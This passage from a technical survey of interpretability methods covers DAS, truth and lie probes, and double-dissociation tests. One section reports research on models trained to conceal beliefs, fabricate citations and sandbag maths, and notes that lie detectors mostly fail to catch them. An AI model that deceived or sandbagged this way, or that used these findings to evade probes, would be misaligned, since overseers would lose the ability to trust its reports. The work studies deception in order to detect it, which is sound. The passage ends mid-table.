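The direction that best predicts a property need not be the one that best transfers it between inputs. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for the second kind directly. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes it as learning a rotation of the activation space, so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates has the effect predicted by a simpler causal model. If P is a matrix whose columns are k perpendicular directions of length 1, the swap is:

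h′ = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose pairs of inputs for which the hypothesis predicts the answer after a swap.
2. Start with k random directions, make the swap and compare the model's output with the prediction.
3. Adjust the directions by gradient descent to reduce the error, leaving the model's weights fixed.
4. Test the learned subspace on new pairs.

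DAS can serve as a reference point for probes. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used it in *Pretty Linear Liars* to study how Llama-2-7B represents birth years. They gave the model prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and swapped the activations' component along one direction between people born in different decades. If that direction carries birth year, the predicted decade should move towards that of the source, the person whose component was swapped in. They measured the mean squared distance between the predicted and source decades over many pairs.

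| Direction | Error after the swap | Angle from the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression probe | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge regression probe | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 6.4 | 0° |

Without any intervention the error was also 13.7, so swapping the ordinary probe's direction achieved nothing, even though that probe fitted the birth years best. Ridge regression differs only in adding a penalty for large weights. Along each principal component of the activations (the perpendicular directions that account for their variance), the probe's weight is:

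weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ sets the penalty. When λ is 0, dividing by a tiny variance turns a tiny covariance into a large weight, so the probe favours low-variance directions, as it did in the two-coordinate example. A larger λ limits the weight on these directions.

On held-out names, the ordinary probe lost its advantage in accuracy, so a standard generalisation test would have revealed its flaw. The same test did not reveal the flaw in a small transformer trained on a synthetic sequence task. There, the ordinary probe was about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on held-out data, but steering with it had virtually no effect.

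Emneby and colleagues chose λ using the intervention results and had no separate set of pairs for the final test, so the ridge result may be slightly inflated. The experiment still shows that a null result for one probe is weak evidence about the model, because Llama-2-7B had a usable birth-year direction that the ordinary probe missed. The best directions only halved the error, so they most likely carry only part of what the model uses.

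### The readout-mediator angle

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, compared a probe with a learned subspace. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?", and it answered 42 percent correctly. At layer 1, a linear probe for the day of the year explained about 98 percent of the variance. It predicted the sine and cosine of the date's position in the yearly cycle, so that 31 December and 1 January were close together.

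Ablating the probe's directions reduced accuracy by 0.6 points. Ablating a learned four-dimensional subspace, which the paper calls a DAS subspace, reduced it from 42 percent to 0. Ablating each of 25 random four-dimensional subspaces reduced it by 0.04 points on average. The pattern held in three other models of up to 9 billion parameters, where ablating the DAS subspace reduced accuracy by between 44 and 51 points and ablating random subspaces had almost no effect.

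They summarise the difference as the readout-mediator angle, the average angle between the probe's subspace and the learned one. To compute it, they find the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on, and average the angles between the paired directions. An angle of 0 means the subspaces coincide.

Random subspaces provide the baseline. A random direction of length 1 in d dimensions spreads its squared length evenly, on average, so a fraction k/d of it falls inside any given k-dimensional subspace. The typical angle between two random k-dimensional subspaces is therefore about:

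arccos √(k/d)

With d = 2,304 and k = 2, the random baseline is 88.3 degrees. The measured angle was also 88.3 degrees, and with larger subspaces it stayed within half a degree of the baseline. The probe was therefore no closer to the learned subspace than a random subspace would be.

But measuring this angle can't replace an ablation. In the same study, the four directions along which activations varied most were also nearly perpendicular to the learned subspace, at 86.7 degrees against a baseline of 87.6, yet ablating them caused an 18.5-point drop. Fadnavis and colleagues prove that a large angle implies a small effect, but they assume that activations vary equally in all directions and that the output depends only on the learned subspace. In their data, about a dozen directions accounted for most of the variance, so a slight overlap with one of those could have a large effect.

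The collapse to 0 percent also needs careful interpretation. Fadnavis and colleagues ablated their subspace during training and searched for the directions whose loss did the most damage, rather than training it to swap information between inputs, as its name implies. Such a search will beat random subspaces whenever the model has any fragile directions. The learned subspace also held about 19 percent of the activation's length, compared with 4 percent for random subspaces and 3 percent for the probe's, so the interventions differed greatly in size.

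After the ablation, none of the model's answers began with a whole number. If the subspace held dates or durations, we would expect wrong numbers, such as 68 days instead of 99. The sparse autoencoder features most aligned with the subspace at layer 1 responded to forms of "to be", which suggests that the ablation may have damaged the model's processing of the question's form. The model still answered all 80 addition problems and all 80 counting problems correctly, and its accuracy on 80 problems about removing items fell from 37.5 to 27.5 percent, so the damage wasn't general. An interchange test in which the answer changed to match the source's duration would be better evidence that the subspace carries durations.

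The null result for the probe is stronger. LEACE, which is designed to erase all linearly readable information about a concept, also caused no loss of accuracy. The model must use the dates to work out the duration, but it didn't depend on the probe's two directions at layer 1, possibly because the 24 later layers could recover the dates from elsewhere. In Pythia 1.4B, a probe for the date explained 95.6 percent of the variance before any training, so much of what such a probe reads may come directly from the words in the prompt.

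### Probes on a network that solves puzzles

The result extends beyond models that predict text. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, examined a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. The low-level state changes several times for each change in the high-level one. Neither produces written reasoning, so a probe has no text to rely on.

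Linear probes classified Sudoku cells as breaking a rule or not with about 88 percent accuracy, and the network's paths through a maze as valid or not with up to 96 percent. Rodrigues and Kang then projected out each probe's direction, which had a small effect, about the same as projecting out an equal number of random directions. Interventions on a whole state had much larger effects. Ablating the high-level state at every step cut accuracy on Sudoku cells by 19.3 points and the share of valid maze paths by 32.5 points. Ablating sets of sparse autoencoder features had intermediate effects.

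The maze experiments also show that probe accuracy is a poor guide to where a computation happens. Probes for path validity scored 95.7 percent on the high-level state and 92.1 percent on the low-level state. The researchers also tried replacing each state with the matching state from another maze. From step 4 onwards, replacing the low-level state reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing the high-level state had little effect until the final step.

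These results show that the probe directions had no special causal role, but the network may still use rule violations or path validity. Each state has 512 coordinates, so removing one direction may leave many other ways to recover the same property. To test whether the network uses the property, the researchers would need to repeat the removal until new probes failed, as in amnesic probing.

### One vector, four tasks

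Positive results can also be hard to interpret. Researchers often assume that a direction stands for one concept and that distance along it measures the concept's strength. This assumption is part of the linear representation hypothesis. Hewitt (2026) tested it in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* by using gradient descent to learn a single steering vector for four tasks, including writing with negative sentiment. At each of four strengths, the vector steered the model towards a different task and not the other three.

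A researcher who tried only one of these strengths could conclude that the direction represents negative sentiment, although at another strength it would appear to represent something else. In a second experiment, Hewitt learned two vectors that each steered the model for a different task, but their sum steered it for an unrelated third task. So even if two directions each pass a steering test, their combined effect may be unpredictable.

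One objection is that gradient descent was used to find these odd vectors, whereas a probe's direction or a difference of averages comes from the model's natural activations. Hewitt replies that nobody has precisely defined which vectors are natural, and that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too. Learned vectors also steer better while preserving output quality. But Hewitt allows that a good account of naturalness may exist, and that some directions may behave linearly.

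The experiments show that a vector can steer a model on a task without its direction representing that task. They don't show how often the meaning of a probe direction changes with steering strength. If a researcher fits a probe before doing any steering, and its direction then has the predicted effect across the whole natural range, a lucky search can't explain the result. This is much better evidence than success at a single steering strength.

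### Can patching create the variable it seems to find?

Interchange interventions use natural values, but they can still produce an effect that the model's normal computation doesn't. Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen with a disconnected direction, which differs between the two inputs but doesn't affect later layers, and a dormant direction, which can affect later layers but has the same value on both inputs.

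Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first disconnected and the second dormant, and the output equals the second. The base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0). Swapping the whole activation gives (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0, so this component does not help the model distinguish the two inputs. Swapping only along the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, does change the output. The source and base differ by √2 along that direction, so the swap adds (1, 1) to the base, giving (0, 1) and raising the output to 1. The inputs differ only in the disconnected coordinate, but the swap transfers half of that difference to the dormant one.

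Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a task where the model completes a sentence with the recipient's name. They used DAS to find a direction in one MLP layer (a block that processes each token separately) that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They don't reject the method as a whole, because they also used it to find a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests of its role.

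Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation in a 2024 reply. Makelov and colleagues themselves discuss another description that fits the algebra. In the example, the activation also has a second diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, and swapping along it lowers the output by 1. We could therefore say that both diagonals carry the variable and their effects normally cancel, so patching one of them reveals a real mechanism. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible as a general account, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would then have to contain such a perfectly balanced pair. Under both descriptions, the whole component has no net effect on this task. The remaining disagreement is about whether a direction counts as used when something else always cancels its effect.

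In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn the comparison with the whole activation into a general check. They prove that if you split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole activation. In the example, the diagonals contribute 1 and −1, which add up to 0. Swapping one part can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole only when the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction, so a larger effect doesn't show that the part isolates the concept better.

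In practice, swapping a single direction often changes the output more than replacing the input does. In a sentiment task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping the whole final activation changed the output exactly as much as replacing the input did, while swapping a single direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS) changed it three times as much. DAS's usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the change that the input itself produces, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models. They worked in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had argued was less prone to illusions. With the usual objective, DAS also produced effects at places where swapping the whole activation had no significant effect.

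An ordinary probe is less prone to this kind of inflation because it is trained without using the model's output, so training can't favor large effects on that output. Researchers can still inflate the effect if they try many probes, layers or penalties and keep whichever gives the largest change. To guard against this, they can make that choice on one set of inputs, test it on another, and compare the effect with that of swapping the whole activation.

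## Do truth and lie probes follow what the model believes or what it says?

To work as a lie detector, a probe must follow what a model believes even when the model says something else. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a false statement as a lie if the model believes it is false when making it, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. In this section, "belief" means only an internal state that marks a claim as true or false and helps determine what the model writes.

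### Why only disagreements can decide

Suppose we have 1,000 claims and somehow know which of them a model believes. We ask the model whether each claim is true, and its answer matches its belief 950 times. One probe reads the belief perfectly, and another reads only the answer. We score each probe on how often its output matches the belief.

| Items | Belief probe | Answer probe |
|---|---|---|
| 950 where belief and answer agree | 950 correct | 950 correct |
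| 50 where they disagree | 50 correct | 0 correct |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 95% |

The answer probe scores 95 percent as a probe for belief, even though it doesn't read belief. Adding more items where the model's answer matches its belief would only hide this problem by raising the score. With 10,000 items and the same 50 disagreements, the answer probe would score 99.5 percent.

Real probes also make mistakes. If each probe is wrong about its own target 4 percent of the time, the belief probe scores 96.0 percent overall and the answer probe scores 91.4 percent. We might attribute that gap to a poor choice of layer. But on the 50 discordant items, where belief and answer disagree, we expect the belief probe to get 48 right and the answer probe to get 2 right.

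A score near 25 out of 50 is ambiguous, because the probe might read both variables or neither. Suppose we code belief and answer as +1 for true and −1 for false, and the readout is their sum. It is +2 or −2 when they agree and 0 when they disagree, so noise determines how the probe classifies the discordant items. We can find out what a probe reads by measuring how much its average readout changes with belief when the answer is fixed, and with the answer when belief is fixed. Both differences are 2 in this example, and both would be 0 for a probe that reads neither variable. Most experiments on lying hold belief fixed and vary the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead held the answer fixed by comparing identical denials, one a lie and the other honest.

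### Making belief and answer disagree

The simplest way to make a model's statements differ from its beliefs is to tell it to lie. Cooney and colleagues built a dataset called Varied Deception by running trivia questions under two system prompts, one encouraging honesty and the other lying. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which is evidence that a wrong answer under the lying prompt was not a mistake. The dataset has about 5,000 samples and uses 64 prompts of each type. The motives for lying include direct orders, pressure and role-play. The dataset's main weakness is that a probe may detect the instruction to lie instead of the lie.

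A persona can also lead a model to affirm things it would normally deny. But the model might be reporting what the character thinks, or it might have temporarily adopted the character's beliefs, in which case its answer matches its belief.

Training a model to give false answers removes the instruction from the prompt, but the model may still not be lying. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might learn the response as a reflex, with no internal sense that it is asserting something false.

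These doubts matter because they could make the labels wrong. Suppose we label all 50 discordant items as lies, but the model sincerely believes its answer in 20 of them. A perfect belief probe would then match our labels on only 60 percent of the items. If the model were sincere in all 50, the perfect belief probe would score 0, the same as a probe that reads only the answer.

We therefore need to know the belief independently of the probe. We can't just ask the model, because it can base its response on anything in the prompt, including the way we ask. For this reason, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue in *Still no lie detector for LLMs* that clever prompting alone cannot reveal what a model really thinks. Economists elicit people's beliefs by offering them bets, but a model can't receive the winnings and may not care about money. Cooney and colleagues add that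 any demonstration of a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies they can already detect in some setting.

We also can't treat every disagreement between a probe and a model's answer as a lie, because a probe that is right when the answer is wrong may just be the better predictor. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk about such disagreements, describes plots of model answers against probe readings. The plots were roughly symmetrical, but they should have shown a distinct cluster if models often knew the truth and said otherwise. The model and the probe seemed to make predictions in different ways, and combining them gave complementary results.

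### A scholar living in 1500

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, studied truth probes using a persona and an intervention. Ghosh asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500, then tested them on falsehoods that people believed at the time. The models called 41 to 89 percent of these falsehoods true, compared with 3 to 6 percent without the persona. Truth probe readouts also shifted towards "true".

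If the probes had been reading an unchanged modern belief, their readouts would have stayed near "false". The two main explanations left are that the persona changed what the models believed, or that the probes follow whatever the models are disposed to affirm.

Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations. Removing them reduced the persona's effect by only 0 to 13 percent, though it should have eliminated most of the effect if the shifted truth readout had been producing the new answers. For example, if a persona raises the share of falsehoods that a model affirms from 5 to 65 percent, a 13 percent reduction in that 60-point effect would lower the share only to about 57 percent.

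A second probe, at the position where the model generates its answer, had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answer, so the probe's readout and the answer shared 67 to 88 percent of their variance. Yet this probe's direction carried only 1 to 18 percent of the persona's effect on the answer. Ghosh concludes that some other feature at the answer position carries most of it. The simplest explanation is that the persona affects the truth readout and the answer separately, which would let the readout predict the answer well without causing it.

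Ghosh found similar results when the models wrote full sentences, and when LoRA training, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, replaced the persona prompt. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less certain of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. As is usual with ablation, the null result might occur because later layers restore what the intervention removed, or because the model holds the same information in a form that no linear probe can detect.

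The experiment also concerns only the change that the persona produced, so truth directions may still play a part in ordinary answers. Marks and Tegmark, for example, made a model treat false statements as true by changing its activations along a truth direction.

It is also unclear what the readouts followed, because beliefs common in 1500 may differ from other falsehoods in ways unrelated to the persona, such as how often they appear in old texts. *When role playing do models believe what they say* reduces this problem by pairing claims that people of the persona's era believed with claims on the same topics that they did not believe. All the claims are false today, so only the persona's endorsement should vary. A readout that rises only for the claims the persona would endorse is following the persona, whereas an equal rise for both groups may mean only that the persona made the probe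 less reliable.

### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute studied seven families of publicly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of the models believed the opposite of what they said. One model, which other researchers had trained to secretly believe its user was female, assumed the user was male 23 percent of the time on tasks where gender mattered. A lie detector may fail on such models because there is no lie to detect, or appear to succeed because it has detected something else.

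They therefore trained 13 new organisms from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. The organisms have seven hidden behaviours between them, including concealing a belief about the user's gender, inventing citations about AI safety, and deliberately underperforming on maths questions in English. To make each organism, the researchers gave the original model a system prompt describing the behaviour and how to deny it, and collected its responses. They used another model to edit the responses for consistency, then fine-tuned the original model on them without the system prompt.

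The organisms write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning contains the belief they then deny. When a user asks one of them whether it believes the user is male or female, it writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing, then answers that it has no information. Cooney and colleagues discarded responses whose reasoning didn't clearly show the belief.

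The reasoning might still have been a script learned in training, so they also tried tasks where the belief mattered only indirectly. One task was to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. Organisms made from the older Qwen version acted consistently with the trained belief in 60 percent of cases, and those made from the newer version did so in 78 percent. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94 percent of unfamiliar maths questions. These results are better evidence of belief than those from previous organisms, though still only probabilistic.

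The study tested three detectors that use activations or output probabilities:

- **Response probe.** A linear probe from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, averaged over the tokens of the model's answer.
- **Did-You-Lie probe.** A new probe that asks the model whether it lied, then reads the activation at its "yes" or "no".
- **Unrelated questions.** A classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 follow-up questions that have nothing to do with the lie.

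The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers classified as honest. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
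| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A fourth detector, a language model that judged the transcript and its written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained organisms. But this judge had an advantage, because the researchers had selected responses in which the organisms' reasoning showed the belief.

The test questions were well suited to separating what the model believed from what it said. A gender organism would falsely deny knowing the user's gender and truthfully deny knowing the user's age or hair colour. A detector that responded only to the denial should have a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, and two of the three detectors scored little higher.

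The probes' AUROC scores show that they still carried some information about lying. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector would flag 1 percent of ordinary responses. The response probe still scored lies higher than honest answers about three times out of four, so part of its poor accuracy probably came from a threshold that no longer suited the model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier reported that this probe caught at least 96 percent of lies when set to flag 1 percent of honest responses. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set that threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2 percent.

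To test whether fine-tuning caused the drop, the researchers gave the original system prompts for the gender organisms to models without that training. The response probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still had close to chance accuracy, so they evidently detect this style of lie poorly whether it comes from a prompt or from fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop. Fine-tuning may have changed how the models represent lying, or it may have given some of them a weaker belief than the prompt did.

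The Did-You-Lie probe also had better training data for separating belief from answer. Its examples included honest models that denied lying, liars that confessed and liars that denied lying. A probe that read only the final "yes" or "no" would have missed every liar that denied lying. The probe's remaining signal is therefore modest evidence that it detects something beyond the answer.

Cooney and colleagues also ran the four detectors on prompted lies from 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detected these lies better in more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between accuracy and a general capability index. This trend may not hold for lies that a model learned in training. The trained organisms came from only two closely related models, and their training started from a prompt, so they may also differ from models that learn to lie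 differently. Nobody trained them to evade the detectors, either.

The researchers conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Newer probes have been better at detecting deception, and *SynthDeception* (2026) reports that Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes can outperform leading monitors that see only a model's actions. But a probe can detect deceptive behaviour without reading the belief behind it.

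### Factuality readouts during a conversation

A probe that distinguishes what a model believes from what it says in one setting may fail to do so in another. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) followed truth probes through whole conversations with Gemma 3, mostly the 27-billion-parameter version, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They call the property the probes measure "factuality".

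They inserted both possible answers to each yes-or-no question, one at a time, and took the readout at the answer token. This let them compare the two answers whichever one the model would have given. For each question they calculated:

margin = readout for the correct answer − readout for the incorrect answer

They then added up the margins. For the question "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", a readout of 3 for "No" and −2 for "Yes" would give a margin of 5. A negative margin means the probe ranks the wrong answer higher.

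In a first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two sample exchanges with wrong answers followed. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent, and the probe's margin became negative. A request for opposite answers is no evidence about those facts, so a probe for belief should have kept a positive margin. This probe seems to have tracked which answer was appropriate to give.

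Lampinen and colleagues then retrained the probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day contexts. The opposite-day questions were discordant items, so a direction that followed the expected answer would no longer fit the training data. They tested the new probe on two conversations, replayed as though the model had taken part. One was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god.

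| Questions | Context | Share of answers that were factual |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | None | 99.0% |
| General facts | Either conversation | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | None | 86.4% |
| Consciousness | Consciousness conversation | 36.4% |
| Chakras | None | 77.8% |
| Chakras | Chakra conversation | 0% |

The probe's margins similarly stayed roughly the same for general facts but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. Training the probe on one type of disagreement had not made it reliable on another.

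Further tests fit better with the model playing a role than with the conversations changing what it believed. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margins flipped back and forth with each side's turn. A science-fiction story about a model gaining consciousness moved the margins much less than the consciousness conversation did. After the chakra conversation, adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier responses moved the margins partly back towards the correct answers. Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation, although brief changes of belief could also produce some of these results.

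A steering experiment gives a different reason for caution, because it suggests that a conversation can change what a direction does. The researchers found a direction at the token before the answer that predicted whether "Yes" was correct. In an empty context, pushing the model's activations along it made the model more likely to say "Yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to say "No". If the conversation had changed only the model's belief, a push towards "true" should still have favoured "Yes".

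This inference has limits. The steering direction came from a different token than the factuality probe, so the experiment doesn't test whether the probe's own direction affects answers. In the consciousness conversation, steering had similar effects before and after. The study also covered few conversations, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed little change in its readouts.

### Four standards for belief

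*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also by Herrmann and Levinstein, sets out four requirements for calling an internal representation a belief. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** Its readouts are mostly correct on claims where we would expect the model to know the truth.
- **Coherence.** Its readouts are logically consistent. A claim and its negation get opposite values, a rephrased claim keeps its value, and the method also works on combinations such as "A and B".
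- **Uniformity.** The same way of decoding it works across different subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on it, in the way we would expect of a belief, to determine its output.

Accuracy is on the list because true beliefs should help explain why models perform well. But researchers can measure it only on settled claims, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested Azaria and Mitchell's probes on data that included negated sentences. Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, so the probes also failed on coherence.

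Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that gives "even" a probability of 0.5 should also give "odd" 0.5. Coherence alone is too weak a test, because "most Westerners believe this" can be about as consistent across claims as "this is true". Uniformity matters because we want to train a probe on settled claims and apply it to claims whose truth we don't know.

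Showing that a model uses a representation requires an intervention, as does Harding's criterion of use. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry in the rain. If we push its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false", and it then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it uses the representation. Lying makes this harder to test, because an honest model and a deceptive one could use the same belief to produce opposite answers. The predicted effect of an intervention therefore depends on what the model is trying to do.

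The models made little use of Ghosh's truth directions, at least for the answers that the persona changed. The readouts shifted as they would if the models' beliefs had changed, but removing the directions had little effect on those answers. A defender of the belief interpretation could say that the models kept their modern beliefs and used some other state to imitate the scholar. That would explain why removing the directions had little effect, but not why the readouts shifted, since they should stay the same if the beliefs do.

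The results of Lampinen and colleagues bear mainly on uniformity. In the same conversation, the correct answer had the higher readout for general facts, but the wrong answer had the higher readout for chakras. If the model stores truth along one dimension but flips its direction for some subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein count this as a different decoding scheme, and the factuality probe would fail on uniformity. If the model's belief about chakras had actually changed, the probe could be uniform and its readouts correct, but the belief would be unstable. The standards don't specify how stable beliefs must be within a conversation, though Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that new information generally shouldn't dislodge some of them.

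Cooney and colleagues' probes also did poorly on uniformity, because training on lies about cities and simple facts generalised poorly to lies about a model's own hidden behaviour. Their scores measure how well the probes detect lies, but it would take an intervention to show whether the model uses the directions the probes found. Splitting a probe's direction into sparse autoencoder features and testing them separately could make that intervention more precise.

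## What have double-dissociation tests found?

To show a double dissociation between a probe and a model's behaviour, researchers need one intervention that changes the probe's readout but not the behaviour, and another that does the reverse. The method comes from neuropsychology, where researchers use the effects of brain damage to infer how the mind is organised. Two studies from 2026 apply versions of it to language models by ablating sparse features.

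### Why two dissociations are better than one

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber set out the argument for double dissociation in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs people's ability to distinguish things by sight. Teuber pointed out that even if the same patients can still distinguish things by touch, this doesn't show that the temporal lobes are specialised for vision. Both abilities might depend on the temporal lobes, with sight more vulnerable to damage. Better evidence would come from also finding patients with damage elsewhere who can no longer distinguish things by touch but still can by sight. A difference in vulnerability can't explain both patterns, because sight would have to be more vulnerable than touch in some patients and less vulnerable in others.

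Davies describes two famous cases in *Double Dissociation* (2010). After brain surgery, a patient known as HM could no longer form new long-term memories but could still repeat six digits in order. After a head injury, another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. The leading model at the time, in which information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, can explain HM's case but not KF's.

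A single dissociation is just as ambiguous for a probe. If an ablation lowers the probe's readout without changing the model's answer, the readout may just be more sensitive than the answer. The readout responds to any change along the probe's direction, however small, whereas the answer changes only when a different token becomes the most likely.

Even two opposite dissociations can have a single cause. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, imagine two patients who have lost different amounts of the same mental resource, such as attention. On one task, performance falls in proportion to the loss. On another, it hardly changes until the loss is large, and then it collapses. The scores might look like this:

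| Patient | Resource left | Score on the proportional task | Score on the task that collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75 | 98 |
| 2 | 30% | 30 | 10 |

Patient 1 beats Patient 2 on both tasks, as we would expect if Patient 1 has more of the resource left. The results still look like a double dissociation because each patient does better on a different task. The psychologist Tim Shallice showed that a stricter test avoids this problem by requiring each patient to outperform the other on one of the tasks. A single resource can't produce that pattern, provided that having more of it never makes performance worse. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves a general version of this result.

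A double-dissociation test of a probe uses two ablations in place of the two patients. One ablation must have the larger effect on the probe's readout, and the other must have the larger effect on the model's behaviour.

### What critics of the inference say

Teuber wrote that "conclusive proof" required double dissociation. Lawrence Weiskrantz, another neuropsychologist, replied that a double dissociation doesn't establish separate mechanisms with logical certainty, though the argument is still valuable. Davies similarly holds that separate mechanisms are one possible explanation, and that researchers have to show it explains the evidence better than the alternatives do.

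A double dissociation shows that two tasks differ somewhere, but the difference may be tiny, and the tasks may share nearly all their machinery. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. We would be wrong to conclude that people digest prawns and peanuts with separate systems.

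Chater also shows that backup strategies can create a double dissociation between tasks that normally use all the same parts. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left hand but can't write on a blackboard with it, while someone with injured legs can write from a chair but can't pick fruit from one. Similarly, a model's answer may have a backup that a readout lacks, because researchers take the readout at a fixed layer, and later layers may restore a missing signal before the model answers.

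In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) argue that researchers who report only extreme cases can mistake random variation for evidence of two mechanisms. They trained a small neural network to produce English plurals and past tenses, then made 1,065 damaged versions of it, each missing a random 3 percent of its connections. Some versions did much worse on irregular nouns than on regular verbs, and others did the opposite, even though the network had no separate modules for the two kinds of word. These opposite cases were the extremes of random variation among the damaged networks.

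Researchers dispute how far this result extends to larger networks. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), argues that earlier double dissociations in very small networks arose largely because single neurons acted as modules. In simulations that avoided such effects, networks without modules generally produced only single dissociations, although general damage could still produce a double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones.

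Neuropsychologists have to assume that two patients' minds were organised the same way before their injuries, whereas researchers studying language models can apply both ablations to the same model and the same prompt. They can also choose exactly what to remove. But the freedom to choose makes the selection problem worse, because a model has thousands of features, and researchers can search among them for sets that produce the pattern they want.

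Neuropsychologists usually use a double dissociation to show that two abilities depend on different parts of the mind, but someone who hopes that a probe reads a variable the model uses wants the readout and the behaviour to depend on the same thing. A perfect double dissociation would show that the probe isn't merely tracking the measured behaviour, but it would also count against the claim that the model uses what the probe reads to produce that behaviour.

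### Tracing the probe and the next token separately

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) introduced a method called concept-targeted attribution. Earlier attribution graphs traced which internal features made a model likely to produce a particular token. But a model may register something that it doesn't express in the next token. For example, after reading a harassment report that quotes an abusive message, it might continue with "removed". A graph of that token would show why the model wrote it, but might leave out how the model recognised the abuse.

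Palit and colleagues therefore traced the probe's score as well, for four concepts: toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. Their method has five steps:

1. **Train the probe.** They take the difference between the average activations for positive and negative examples at each layer. They then choose a layer where the score for positive examples rises steeply and the probe is close to its best accuracy. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, this is layer 22.
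2. **Break the computation into features.** A cross-layer transcoder approximates the output of the model's MLP blocks as a sum of sparse features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reproduces what a block computes instead of reconstructing an activation. A feature from one layer can contribute to the output of several later layers.
3. **Build two graphs for each prompt.** One graph traces the features that contribute to the probe's score, and the other traces those that contribute to the score of the next token.
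4. **Prune and compare.** They keep the features that together account for 80 percent of the effect on each target. This gives three sets: features only in the probe graph, features only in the token graph, and features in both.
5. **Ablate each set.** They record the new probe score and whether the model's most likely next token has changed.

To estimate one feature's influence on another, the method multiplies three things:

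attribution = f · J · g

f is the vector that the first feature writes to the residual stream, and g is the vector that the second feature reads. J describes how a small change travels between them while the model's attention patterns and other nonlinear steps stay fixed. If a feature writes at several layers, the method sums the results across those layers. At the end of the probe graph, g is the probe's direction. The estimates are approximate because the nonlinear steps can change in a real ablation.

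Palit and colleagues ran the ablations on 50 prompts for each concept. The table shows the average probe score in Gemma-2-2B and, in brackets, the share of next tokens that changed.

| Concept | No ablation | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
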